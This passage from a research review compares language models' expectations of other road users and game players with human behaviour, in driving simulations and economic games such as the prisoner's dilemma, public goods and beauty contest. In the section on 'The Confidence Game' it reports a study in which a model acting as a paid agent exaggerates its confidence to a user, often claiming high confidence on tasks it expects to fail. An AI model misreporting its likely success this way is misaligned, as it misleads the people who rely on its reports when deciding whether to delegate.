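The models took over from one of the players for two seconds at a time, and a neural network trained on the human games estimated what would have happened. The prompt stated the scoring, yet the models erred in different directions. GPT-5.4-Mini was less likely than people to collide and also less likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite was more likely to do both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick were more likely than people to collide but no more likely to cross first.

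Telling the models to put safety first reduced collisions but made them overcautious, which shows that a prompt could change how assertive they were. Telling them to infer the other player's intention before acting brought no significant improvement. The best prompt described three habits that the researchers had found in successful human encounters: making the outcome clear early, going when the other yields and yielding when the other goes, and respecting an advantage in position or speed. The last habit mattered most when a model was paired with a copy of itself, because identical players need some difference between them to decide who goes first.

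The recorded players could not react to the models. Someone who would have braked for a pushier opponent carried on, so the test may overstate the danger of assertive play. The researchers therefore trained small, fast programs to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash under each prompt, and 24 people played against them live. The version with the three habits earned the pair 43% more points than two people usually earned together, but it beat the safety-first version by only 12%.

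Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov's *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) provides the best evidence for something like a temperament. They had two copies of the same model drive toward a merge where neither car had priority, and compared the results with those of people in the same task.

| | Collisions | Average gap at the merge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8% | 3.85 m |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0% | 9.28 m |
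| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5% | 3.84 m |

Gemini's average gap looks similar to a human driver's only because it excludes collisions. The researchers then removed parts of the prompt one at a time. o3's average gap stayed between 9 and 11 metres throughout, even without the instruction to keep a safe distance. Gemini was less stable. Its collision rate rose to 31% without the instruction to avoid collisions and to 38% without the record of recent movements, but fell to 15% without the instruction to drive like a human. A model can therefore behave consistently in one task, but Gemini's collisions depended at least as much on the information it had as on the priorities in its prompt.

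Instructions can also outweigh a model's habits. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two copies of Gemma 3 12B bargained openly over road space, one on behalf of self-driving cars and the other on behalf of human drivers. They agreed in 32% of trials when both were instructed to be aggressive, and in 99% when both were instructed to be fair.

### Wrong belief, fear of collision or poor timing

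DeepSeek could have stalled because it expected the pedestrian to step out, because it weighted a collision very heavily, or because it chose to go but moved too slowly to finish in time. As in the earlier junction examples, we can't tell from the stop alone whether the cause is belief or preference.

Kumar's scoring rewards boldness. A clean crossing scores about 1 and a collision −1, and the average score for always stopping implies that a stall without a collision scores about 0.25. If the chance of a clean crossing is p, going scores p − (1 − p) on average, which beats stalling when p is above about 62%. A driver who weighed the harm of hitting a pedestrian realistically would want to be far more certain before going. The driver could never be that certain about someone who has lurched toward the road and is still standing beside it, but could come very close with a car that has stopped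 at a junction. Requiring the same high certainty in both cases could therefore produce both DeepSeek's 98% and its 17%, without any false belief. But so could a reasonable threshold combined with overestimating the chance that pedestrians will step out. The nudging in the logged run looks more like bad timing than either.

Kumar's benchmark can't separate these because models never have to state a probability. Kumar suggests making models keep an explicit belief about the other road user and update it as they go. Varying the stated penalty for a collision would also help. A model that stalls to avoid a collision should go sooner when the penalty falls, while one that can't time its move should keep stalling.

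Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) did ask models for forecasts, but only yes-or-no ones. In *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety*, they gave older models descriptions of real encounters at 18 junctions in Minnesota and asked whether the driver would yield to the pedestrian. The precision and recall they report imply that about 44% of the drivers yielded, and also show how often each model predicted yielding.

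| Model | Predicted to yield | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 85% |

GPT-4o-mini expected far too little yielding. The two DeepSeek models were equally accurate but erred in opposite directions, so even models from the same company can have different biases. The prompts included hints from the same data, for example that drivers going faster than 20 mph often don't yield. The models might be less accurate without them.

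Another way to find the cause is to give the model forecasts and see whether it drives better. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) did this in *Jev with Foresight*, using simulated highway merges and Jev, a fast model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Given only a description of the scene, Jev collided in 26.0% of runs. When a separate program gave it a forecast of what each possible action would lead to over the next two seconds, it collided in 2.4%. With the same forecasts, the newer GPT-6-luna collided in 0.6%, but it took 2.2 seconds per decision, and a decision was due every half second. The researchers didn't run GPT-6-luna without forecasts, so how well it predicts other drivers on its own remains unknown.

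The improvement suggests that Jev's main problem was difficulty working out consequences, rather than a preference for risky actions. The forecasts came with an instruction to avoid any action labelled dangerous if a safe one was available, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect. Crude forecasts, which assumed that the surrounding traffic would hold its speed and direction, cut collisions almost as much, to 2.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from simple arithmetic about gaps and speeds, with little need to predict how other people would respond.

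Predicting other drivers' responses mattered more when a passenger asked the car to stop. On a simulated roundabout, the crude forecasts did not account for the driver behind slowing down, and they flagged braking as a rear-end collision risk in 87% of decisions. The car took 8.3 seconds to stop with these forecasts and 2.2 seconds with forecasts that accounted for the other driver's braking.

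## What language models expect of others in one-shot games

The models in Kumar's driving test were not asked for a probability, so the test could not separate their forecasts from the weight they gave to avoiding a collision. This is easier with economists' games, because researchers can describe a game in a paragraph, ask a model for both its forecast and its move, and compare the forecast with records of what people did.

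Several studies have found that language models cooperate more than people do, but the models' moves alone can't establish whether they expect too much cooperation from others.

### Why a generous move is poor evidence of an optimistic forecast

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p). Defecting therefore earns 1 + p points more on average, so in a single round it is more profitable whatever a player expects the other to do, and its advantage grows as cooperation becomes more likely.

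Repetition changes this, because a player may cooperate now in the hope that the other player will cooperate later. Affonso's dilemma lasted ten rounds, and the 25 models in the study cooperated between 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions, so whether language models cooperate more than people depends on the model.

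How often models cooperate also seems to depend on the test. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that no model's cooperation rate fell between 20% and 50%, the usual range for people. Affonso found several models in that range, including GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing, while several models kept cooperating even when partners changed. All three studies recorded the models' moves but not their forecasts of other players' moves.

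Models often fail to act on their own forecasts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares three models' moves with their beliefs about the opponent, measured both from what the models stated and from their internal activity. In about 95% of games, the best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play, and the same pattern held for stated beliefs. A model's forecast therefore can't reliably be inferred from its move, even in games where the forecast should matter.

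### GPT-4o's forecasts against people's choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, asked for both. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three games that the economists Van Leeuwen and Alger had run with 112 people. Each game had six versions with different payoffs. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Another was a trust game, in which the first player can make an investment that the second then shares or keeps. The third was an ultimatum game with only two offers, an equal split and an unequal one, where rejecting the unequal split leaves both players with 10 points.

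GPT-4o gave its own choices in both roles and forecast how likely the other player was to make each choice. The table shows averages over the six versions of each game. Errors are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Choice | People who made it | People's forecast | GPT-4o's forecast | People's error | GPT-4o's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 33% | 53% | +3 | +23 |
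| Dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 28% | 67% | −3 | +36 |
| Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 11% | 33% | +5 | +27 |
| Trust: invests | 44% | 42% | 59% | −2 | +15 |
| Trust: returns a share | 33% | 28% | 64% | −5 | +31 |
| Ultimatum: offers an equal split | 51% | 50% | 61% | −1 | +10 |
| Ultimatum: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 83% | 63% | −8 | −28 |

GPT-4o overestimated cooperation by an average of 29 points in the dilemma and 23 in the trust game. In the ultimatum game, it slightly overestimated how fair proposers would be and greatly underestimated how willing responders would be to accept a poor offer. Accepting a poor offer is a form of yielding, so GPT-4o expected responders to yield less than they did.

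GPT-4o's forecasts were off by 24 points on average, compared with 4 for people. The human figures are averages too, so individuals' errors may have cancelled out. Answering "50%" to every question would have given an average error of 21 points, slightly lower than GPT-4o's. Its seven forecasts all lie between 33% and 67%, while the true figures run from 6% to 91%. The forecasts are too high overall, and they are also underconfident because they are too close to 50%.

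GPT-4o's forecasts hardly responded to the payoffs either. When a second player in the dilemma could get 90 points by defecting and 45 by cooperating, 15% of people cooperated after the first player had done so. When the choice was between 80 and 75, half did. People's forecasts rose from 20% in the first version to 41% in the second, while GPT-4o's rose only from 63% to 68%. GPT-4o therefore overestimated cooperation more when the second player had more to gain by defecting.

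How much this matters depends on the break-even point, as it did at the junction. In one version of the trust game, a player who doesn't invest has 30 points, while an investor ends with 50 if the other player returns a share and 10 if not. Investing is better if

50r + 10(1 − r) > 30,

or when r, the chance of a return, is above 50%. GPT-4o put r at 60% and invested in 98% of sessions. Only 18% of people returned a share, so investing against them would have earned 17.2 points on average instead of 30. GPT-4o's forecast was on the wrong side of the break-even point in three of the six versions. In the other three it was also too high, but investing was the right choice anyway.

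The pessimistic error could lose a model just as many points. In the most unequal version of the ultimatum game, the proposer can ask for 85 points and leave the responder 15. GPT-4o expected 36% of responders to accept, but 81% did. Asking for 85 would have earned about 71 points on average, but GPT-4o nearly always offered the equal split, which earned 50. It may have been repeating the well-known finding from other ultimatum experiments that people reject insulting offers.

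### Generous beyond its own forecasts

GPT-4o cooperated as first player in 97% of dilemmas but expected only 53% of others to do so. In the version where defecting earned the second player twice as much, GPT-4o's forecasts gave cooperating first an expected value of 32 points and defecting first 39, yet it cooperated in 94% of sessions. As second player, it cooperated 98% of the time after learning that the first player had cooperated, even though defecting always earned more.

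Lu and colleagues fitted a simple model of preferences to these choices. For GPT-4o, each point by which it finished ahead of the other player reduced the value of the outcome by 0.61 points, compared with 0.24 for people. In that same version, a second player who defects gets 90 points and leaves the other with 10. If we ignore the smaller terms in the model, GPT-4o would value this at 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, which is less than the 45 it gets by cooperating. A typical person would value it at about 71. Lu and colleagues warn that these numbers summarise behaviour, not what happens inside the language model. Even so, GPT-4o's generosity can be explained without assuming that it is optimistic about what the other player will do.

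The prompt followed the instructions for the human subjects and did not specify who the other participant was. If GPT-4o had assumed that it was playing a copy of itself, its forecasts of 53% and 67% would have been far too low, because its copies cooperated at least 97% of the time in those positions. A human opponent is the more natural assumption because the instructions were written for humans, but the errors in the table depend on that assumption.

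### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The beauty contest tests a different kind of forecast. It is the guessing game introduced earlier with the level-k model, in which the number from 0 to 100 closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k:

| Level | Expects the others to average | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No forecast | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
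| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to a guess of zero, the only equilibrium when players may choose any number in the range. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) describes a variant in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. A player who believes the others are 40% level-0 and 60% level-1 expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7.

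Students in Nagel's original experiment guessed 36.7 on average. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), a later replication with language models, reports average guesses for five models that range from 2.8 to 22.2. The mean of those averages is 15.6, or 18.8 without the lowest. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) sums up the replication's results as "around 18 against the human 37".

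Players guess low because they expect the others to guess low, usually because they believe the others will reason through several steps. A low guess doesn't mean that a model expects others to be kind, since only the closest guess wins the prize and guessing doesn't involve yielding to anyone. Expecting others to reason through more steps also has no fixed connection with expecting them to be assertive. In the junction game, a level-1 driver waits and a level-2 driver goes, so crediting someone with an extra step of reasoning can mean expecting either more yielding or less.

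The gap between 18 and 37 also overstates the models' error, because the right guess against Nagel's students was two-thirds of 36.7, or 24.5. Multiplying a player's guess by 1.5 gives the average the player must have expected from the others, if we ignore the small effect of the player's own number. The next table gives this expected average for Nagel's students and a later group of first-year students.

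| Player | Expected average, Nagel's students | Expected average, first-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.2 | 23.9 |
| The students themselves | 55.1 | 44.0 |
| Actual average | 36.7 | 29.3 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do, and both columns support this. Compared with how the students actually reasoned, all five models overestimated Nagel's students, but four underestimated the first-years. Students in both groups underestimated one another, and their errors were larger than most of the models' errors.

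The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model may therefore guess low because it fails to imitate a student, because it predicts students' choices poorly, or both.

When Kader and Lee changed the target from two-thirds of the average to four-thirds, which pushes the reasoning up toward 100 instead of down toward zero, most models showed no steps of reasoning. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training data mostly covered versions in which the numbers fall. Some low guesses may therefore come from a memorized solution to the standard game, which makes it harder to treat overestimating others' reasoning as a general habit.

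In another game, two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 is the best reply to 20, and 18 is the best reply to 19. People mostly asked for 17 or 18, whereas most of the models asked for 19 or 20. A player who asks for 19 expects the other to ask for 20, so in this game the models expected too little reasoning from people.

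### A model that expected too little trust

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a model that underestimated how readily its counterpart would go along with it. In its game, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to attempt it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports high or low confidence. It is paid whenever the user delegates, even if it fails, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

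Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself costs her 4, and the agent's fee is 1. Doing it herself leaves her with 6. Delegating leaves her, on average, with 10 times the chance of success, minus 1, so she should delegate when she thinks that chance is above 70%. She also remembers failures, so in a second round she can stop trusting the agent.

The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and asked what payoff it expected from each report. Dividing its expected first-round payoff by the fee gives the probability it assigned to delegation. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a report of high confidence, that probability averaged 0.678. The model also underestimated how secure its reputation was. When it was guaranteed the second-round fee, it expected only 44% of that amount.

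These forecasts affected the model's behaviour. When it assigned different values to the two reports, it chose the one it valued more highly 95% of the time. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Where the theory recommends always exaggerating, the model exaggerated about 72% of the time, and Arghal and colleagues attribute this restraint to its pessimism about the user. A more accurate forecast would presumably have led it to exaggerate more often.

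The delegation was certain only because the user was a formula that followed the theory exactly. A real person might hesitate, and then 0.678 could be a reasonable forecast. When the true probability is 1, any lower forecast counts as pessimistic. GPT-4o's forecasts were too low for something nearly everyone did and too high for something almost nobody did. A model that gives middling answers when unsure would make both errors without being optimistic or pessimistic about people in general.

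### What people expect of language models

People also misjudge language models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest for £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share choosing zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

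With only three players, a player's own number noticeably affects the average, and the guess that hits the target exactly is four-sevenths of the others' expected average. The students' guesses therefore imply that they expected other people to average about 51 and the models to average about 40. Both models, which were early versions from 2023, had chosen 50. The students overestimated the models' reasoning, but this didn't hurt their chances of winning, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

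Eleven students chose zero against the models. Six of them explained that the models could reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. So only four people in this experiment provide evidence that people expect language models to be more cooperative than humans. When Karpus and colleagues asked people directly to predict how cooperative humans and AI agents would be, they found no significant difference. The students may also have guessed lower against the models because they all played against humans first and understood the game better by then. If the session that began with the relevant human game is excluded, the fall in guesses shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant.

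In some games, people may not distinguish between human and language-model opponents. *Not Yet* (2026) describes tournaments in which more than 200 people and a set of language models played Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. The people did better than the models and seemed to choose much the same strategies whether they faced people or models.

Language models expect other language models to reason more strategically than humans. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play the beauty contest and varied only the description of the opponents. Twenty-one guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans, typically guessing zero against AI and 20 against humans. Kim calls this self-awareness, but a model could do the same because its training text describes computers as logical.

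A guess of 20 implies an expected average of 30, which was a good forecast for humans. The forecast about AI overestimated how sophisticated a mixed field of models would be. If all 28 models had played each other with their typical guesses, the average would have been about 9 and the target about 6. The models that guessed zero would have lost to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older and smaller model that typically guessed 3.

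### Which errors shrink with capability

Alekseenko and colleagues also gave the Nagel version of the contest to Llama models of different sizes. The winning number was 24.5.

| Llama model | Average guess | Distance from the winning number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 53.0 | +28.5 |
| 3 billion | 38.7 | +14.2 |
| 8 billion | 42.5 | +18.0 |
| 70 billion | 34.1 | +9.6 |
| 405 billion | 17.7 | −6.8 |
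| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | −21.7 |

As models get larger, their guesses mostly fall toward the right answer, then continue below it. Alekseenko and colleagues treat nearness to zero as a sign of sophistication, and by that standard Maverick is the best model in the table. But it predicts students' choices less accurately than every model except the smallest. Teo likewise finds that, in the Qwen 2.5 family, a model's size determines how many steps of reasoning it displays.

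Knowing who the opponent is helps more than extra steps of reasoning. In Kim's test, GPT-3.5 guessed 50 against every opponent, while newer models lowered their guesses for stronger opponents and stayed near 20 for humans. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) supports this. Over many trials, GPT-5 was more accurate than people at judging how deeply its opponents reasoned, and its advantage grew as the opponents became more sophisticated. A DeepSeek model adapted well only to simpler opponents.

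The mismatch between forecasts and moves also seems to shrink. When Lu and colleagues repeated their games with o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models trained to reason before answering, the moves were consistent with the forecasts and changed with the payoffs. The model in the Confidence Game was similarly consistent.

Forecasts of cooperation have not changed in the same way. Both small reasoning models tended to report low expectations of cooperation and almost never cooperated themselves, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game. Roughly a third of people cooperated in the dilemma and returned money in the trust game, so a forecast near zero would be too low by about as much as GPT-4o's was too high. An agent with that forecast would turn down profitable investments. In the trust game's most favourable version, for instance, 51% of people returned a share, and 20% would have been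 enough to make investing worthwhile.

Affonso's results give no reason to expect newer models to converge on the human rate. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. A model that predicts another model's behaviour from an earlier version could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how often the newer version cooperates.

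## Whether language models revise their expectations in repeated games

GPT-4o's poor forecasts came from one-shot games, which end before a player can learn anything. In a repeated game, players see what the others did after each round, so a model that starts with a wrong forecast has a chance to correct it. Doing so could affect whether the players cooperate. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) notes that, in research on people, the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is not enough to produce much cooperation, which also depends on what players believe about the opponent's strategy.

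### The public goods game

In the usual version of this game, four players each receive 20 tokens in every round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so it produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it up. A player who contributes c tokens, when the other three contribute T between them, ends the round with

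20 − c + 0.4(c + T) = 20 − 0.6c + 0.4T.

A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token they contribute, whatever T is, so contributing nothing always earns a player the most in a single round. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A free-rider who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends with 44, and the others end with 24 each.

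People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and then less and less, a pattern that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) traces back to experiments in the 1980s. One cause is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to. Suppose three players match the average they saw from the others in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. The three start with 10 tokens each, then contribute 6.7, 4.4 and 3.0 in the next three rounds. Each time one of them lowers an expectation that was too high, the other two have reason to lower theirs, even though none of them has become more selfish.

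Contributions fall more slowly in real groups. In the Swiss data that Teo uses, 96 people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* simulated a conditional cooperator in the same game, and its contributions fell from 48% of its tokens to 7%, which is also about 0.9 tokens a round. A simulated player that learned only from its own past payoffs cut its contributions by 3 percentage points. In a simulation, at least, revising expectations about others is therefore enough to produce a decline about as large as the one in humans.

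### Contributions that stay flat or rise

Teo had groups of four copies of Qwen 2.5 play ten rounds. The models ranged in size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Teo tested 360 combinations of size, prompt wording and other settings. At every size, average contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with wording that stressed competition. In the last round, models trained to follow instructions and given a neutral prompt contributed 8.0 to 15.6 tokens, compared with about 3 for people.

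Other model families behave similarly. Of the eleven open models with complete results in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less. Google's Gemma 2 went from contributing half its tokens to contributing nearly all of them. Two of the three that didn't change had contributed everything from the start, so they couldn't contribute more.

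Teo concludes that the models pick a level of play to suit the type of game and keep to it without updating their beliefs. When the largest model was told what the other three players would contribute and asked for its own contribution, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in their average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. But its contributions, unlike people's, didn't fall over ten rounds.

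But flat contributions don't prove that the models' expectations stayed the same, because each model was playing with copies of itself. Suppose every copy contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 of the average it expects from the others. If all four expect 10, they all contribute 10, so their expectations are correct in every round. If they start out expecting 8, they contribute 8.8, then expect 8.8 and contribute about 9.3, gradually approaching 10, much as Teo's models did. For contributions to decline as they do among humans, someone has to contribute less than the others expect, and a group of near-identical players may not include such a player. Teo wrote a prompt asking models to predict the others' next contributions, but the published results cover only the models' own contributions.

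*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models shifted toward defection by the end of ten-round games, including a three-player public goods game. The players knew when the game would end, which could explain the shift even if their expectations of each other didn't change.

### Defecting in the last round

A self-interested player keeps everything in the final round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt, and the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. The model did respond to the kind of game described in the prompt, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

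Affonso found last-round defection in a benchmark of 25 models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but it never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at first and still did so 57% of the time in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time.

Teo suggests that only models larger than those in the Qwen study can reason backward from the end. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in design. Affonso's last-round figures pool several games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can only cooperate or defect, whereas Teo's players could contribute anywhere from 0 to 20. Affonso's largest models also faced scripted opponents instead of copies of themselves. Affonso's prompts stated the round number, but that can't be the whole explanation,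 since Teo's test also announced the last round. Separating these causes would require running both sets of models through the same game.

Neither result is much evidence about beliefs, because the last round is in effect a one-shot dilemma. Defecting in that round may not even show that a model understands the incentives. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, three of ten models defected in the last round when they had nothing to gain from it.

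How models respond to their opponent's previous move is more informative. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 83.6% and 0.3%. Affonso argues that Claude's occasional forgiveness stops one defection from trapping both players in mutual defection, but the escape would be slow. If two copies of Opus were both defecting, the chance that at least one would cooperate in the next round is 1 − 0.955², or 8.8%. That implies an average wait of about 11 rounds, which is longer than the ten-round game. For two copies of Gemini 3 Flash, the average wait would be about 170 rounds. These rates include games against opponents that always defect, where forgiving is pointless, so the models may be more forgiving with more cooperative partners.

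### Tracking beliefs inside the reasoning

A model that keeps defecting may have misjudged its opponent, or it may have judged its opponent correctly and decided that defecting would score more points. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) looked for the model's judgment of its opponent in the reasoning it writes before each move. They ran 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using the payoffs given earlier for Affonso's version (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects). They told the model that there was a 70% chance of another round after each one, but every game lasted 30 rounds, and the model saw only the latest ten.

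The opponent followed one of five rules. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the model defects, then defects in every later round. The other three rules were to always cooperate, to always defect, and to choose at random.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it, as a multiple-choice question, which of the five opponents it was facing. They recorded the probability it gave each answer. In a separate question, they asked for its next move, so they could compare how its belief and its decision developed. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those at the end.

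| Opponent | Correctly identified: before / after | Probability of the best move: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% / 88% | 27% / 83% |
| Always defects | 91% / 96% | 34% / 94% |
| Random | 0% / 26% | 32% / 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% / 21% | 41% / 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% / 51% | 71% / 35% |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit for tat. Against tit for tat, it hardly improved identification of the opponent and halved the probability of cooperating, which is the best move.

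The model therefore misidentified its opponent at the end of about half of the tit-for-tat rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues don't report what share of those wrong answers were "always defects", but they found that the model made this mistake more often as mutual defections accumulated. The average probability it assigned to tit for tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its own probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

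In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, it was nearly certain by the fiftieth sentence that its opponent was playing tit for tat. It then reconsidered one of its own early defections, and within about ten sentences the probability it gave to tit for tat had fallen to almost zero. The 94.6% figure overstates the problem, because the readings swing widely and could land on the right answer by chance. The questions also list five opponents that the model might not have thought of unprompted.

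### How distrust confirms itself

When the model defects against tit for tat, the opponent defects in the next round. After ten rounds of this, the model can see only mutual defection. An opponent that always defects would have left the same record, and so would grim trigger once the model had set it off. The model may be reasoning perfectly well from that record, but its own moves have removed the evidence that would distinguish the three strategies. A self-driving car that slows at every junction similarly removes the evidence that would distinguish assertive drivers from those who would have yielded.

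Over the 30 rounds, constant mutual defection earns each player 30 points, while constant cooperation earns 90. A single cooperative move would give the model new evidence, because a tit-for-tat opponent would cooperate in the next round. But the model expressed less confusion as the games went on, whether or not its belief was right, so it had less reason to check.

Against the random opponent, a wrong belief did no harm. The model identified that opponent only 26% of the time but gave the best move a probability of 87%, because an opponent that ignores the model's moves can't reward cooperation. The 88% against grim trigger is more misleading, because defecting was usually the best move there only because an earlier defection had permanently ended cooperation. An accurate belief can also be bad for the other player. In one game against the opponent that always cooperates, the model cooperated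 for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

These findings all come from one fairly small model, but other models have related faults. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss were influenced too much by the first and latest moves, and drifted further from Bayes' rule as games went on.

Models can also be slow to learn in purely competitive games. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared people with six models at rock-paper-scissors against simple scripted opponents. One opponent repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. On average, people finished 6.4 wins ahead of this opponent and the models finished 6.4 behind. The models did better than people against a different script, so they may just have had habits that suited one opponent and not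 the other.

### Partners who never contribute

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, included free-riders, which Teo's groups lacked. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known probability that a catastrophe destroys everything they have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round. At a 90% risk, reaching the target with equal shares leaves each player with 20, compared with an average of 4 if nobody contributes. At a 10% risk, contributing nothing leaves an average of 36, so the target isn't worth reaching.

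In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. The researchers then placed single models among five scripted partners for 1,000 games. In 700 of these the best response was to contribute nothing, and no model managed it even once. That is a harsh standard, because the models didn't know that their partners followed scripts and could reasonably have contributed early on to see what happened. The games with partners who never contributed show more clearly which models adjusted:

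| Model | Units contributed while the target was possible | Units contributed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

With partners like these, the target becomes impossible to reach after about six rounds, when a player contributing 2 units a round has put in 12. Claude and GPT cut back well before then, so experience did change their behavior. Gemini kept contributing until the target was impossible to reach. Qwen and Grok continued even after that, which no expectation about their partners could justify.

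Some of these contributions had little to do with beliefs. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk of catastrophe was zero and contributing achieved nothing. When the researchers told Claude that only its own cash payoff mattered, its contributions at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3.

Qwen also usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which its partners couldn't have learned about in time. When a mixed group needed exactly one more round of equal shares, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. At a 90% risk, the Qwen player gave up a certain 20 units for a one-in-ten chance of 22 by withholding its last 2.

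Nine rounds of equal shares are decent evidence that a tenth will follow, so Gemini's partners would have needed a safety margin rather than a better interpretation of past rounds. If r is the chance that one partner drops out, a player who sticks to the equal share expects 20 − 18r at that level of risk. Contributing 2 extra in the last round secures the target and guarantees the player 18, which is better whenever r is above 11%. Groups of Claude contributed slightly more than an equal share, so they could reach the target with one Qwen among them.

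### A concession that restored cooperation

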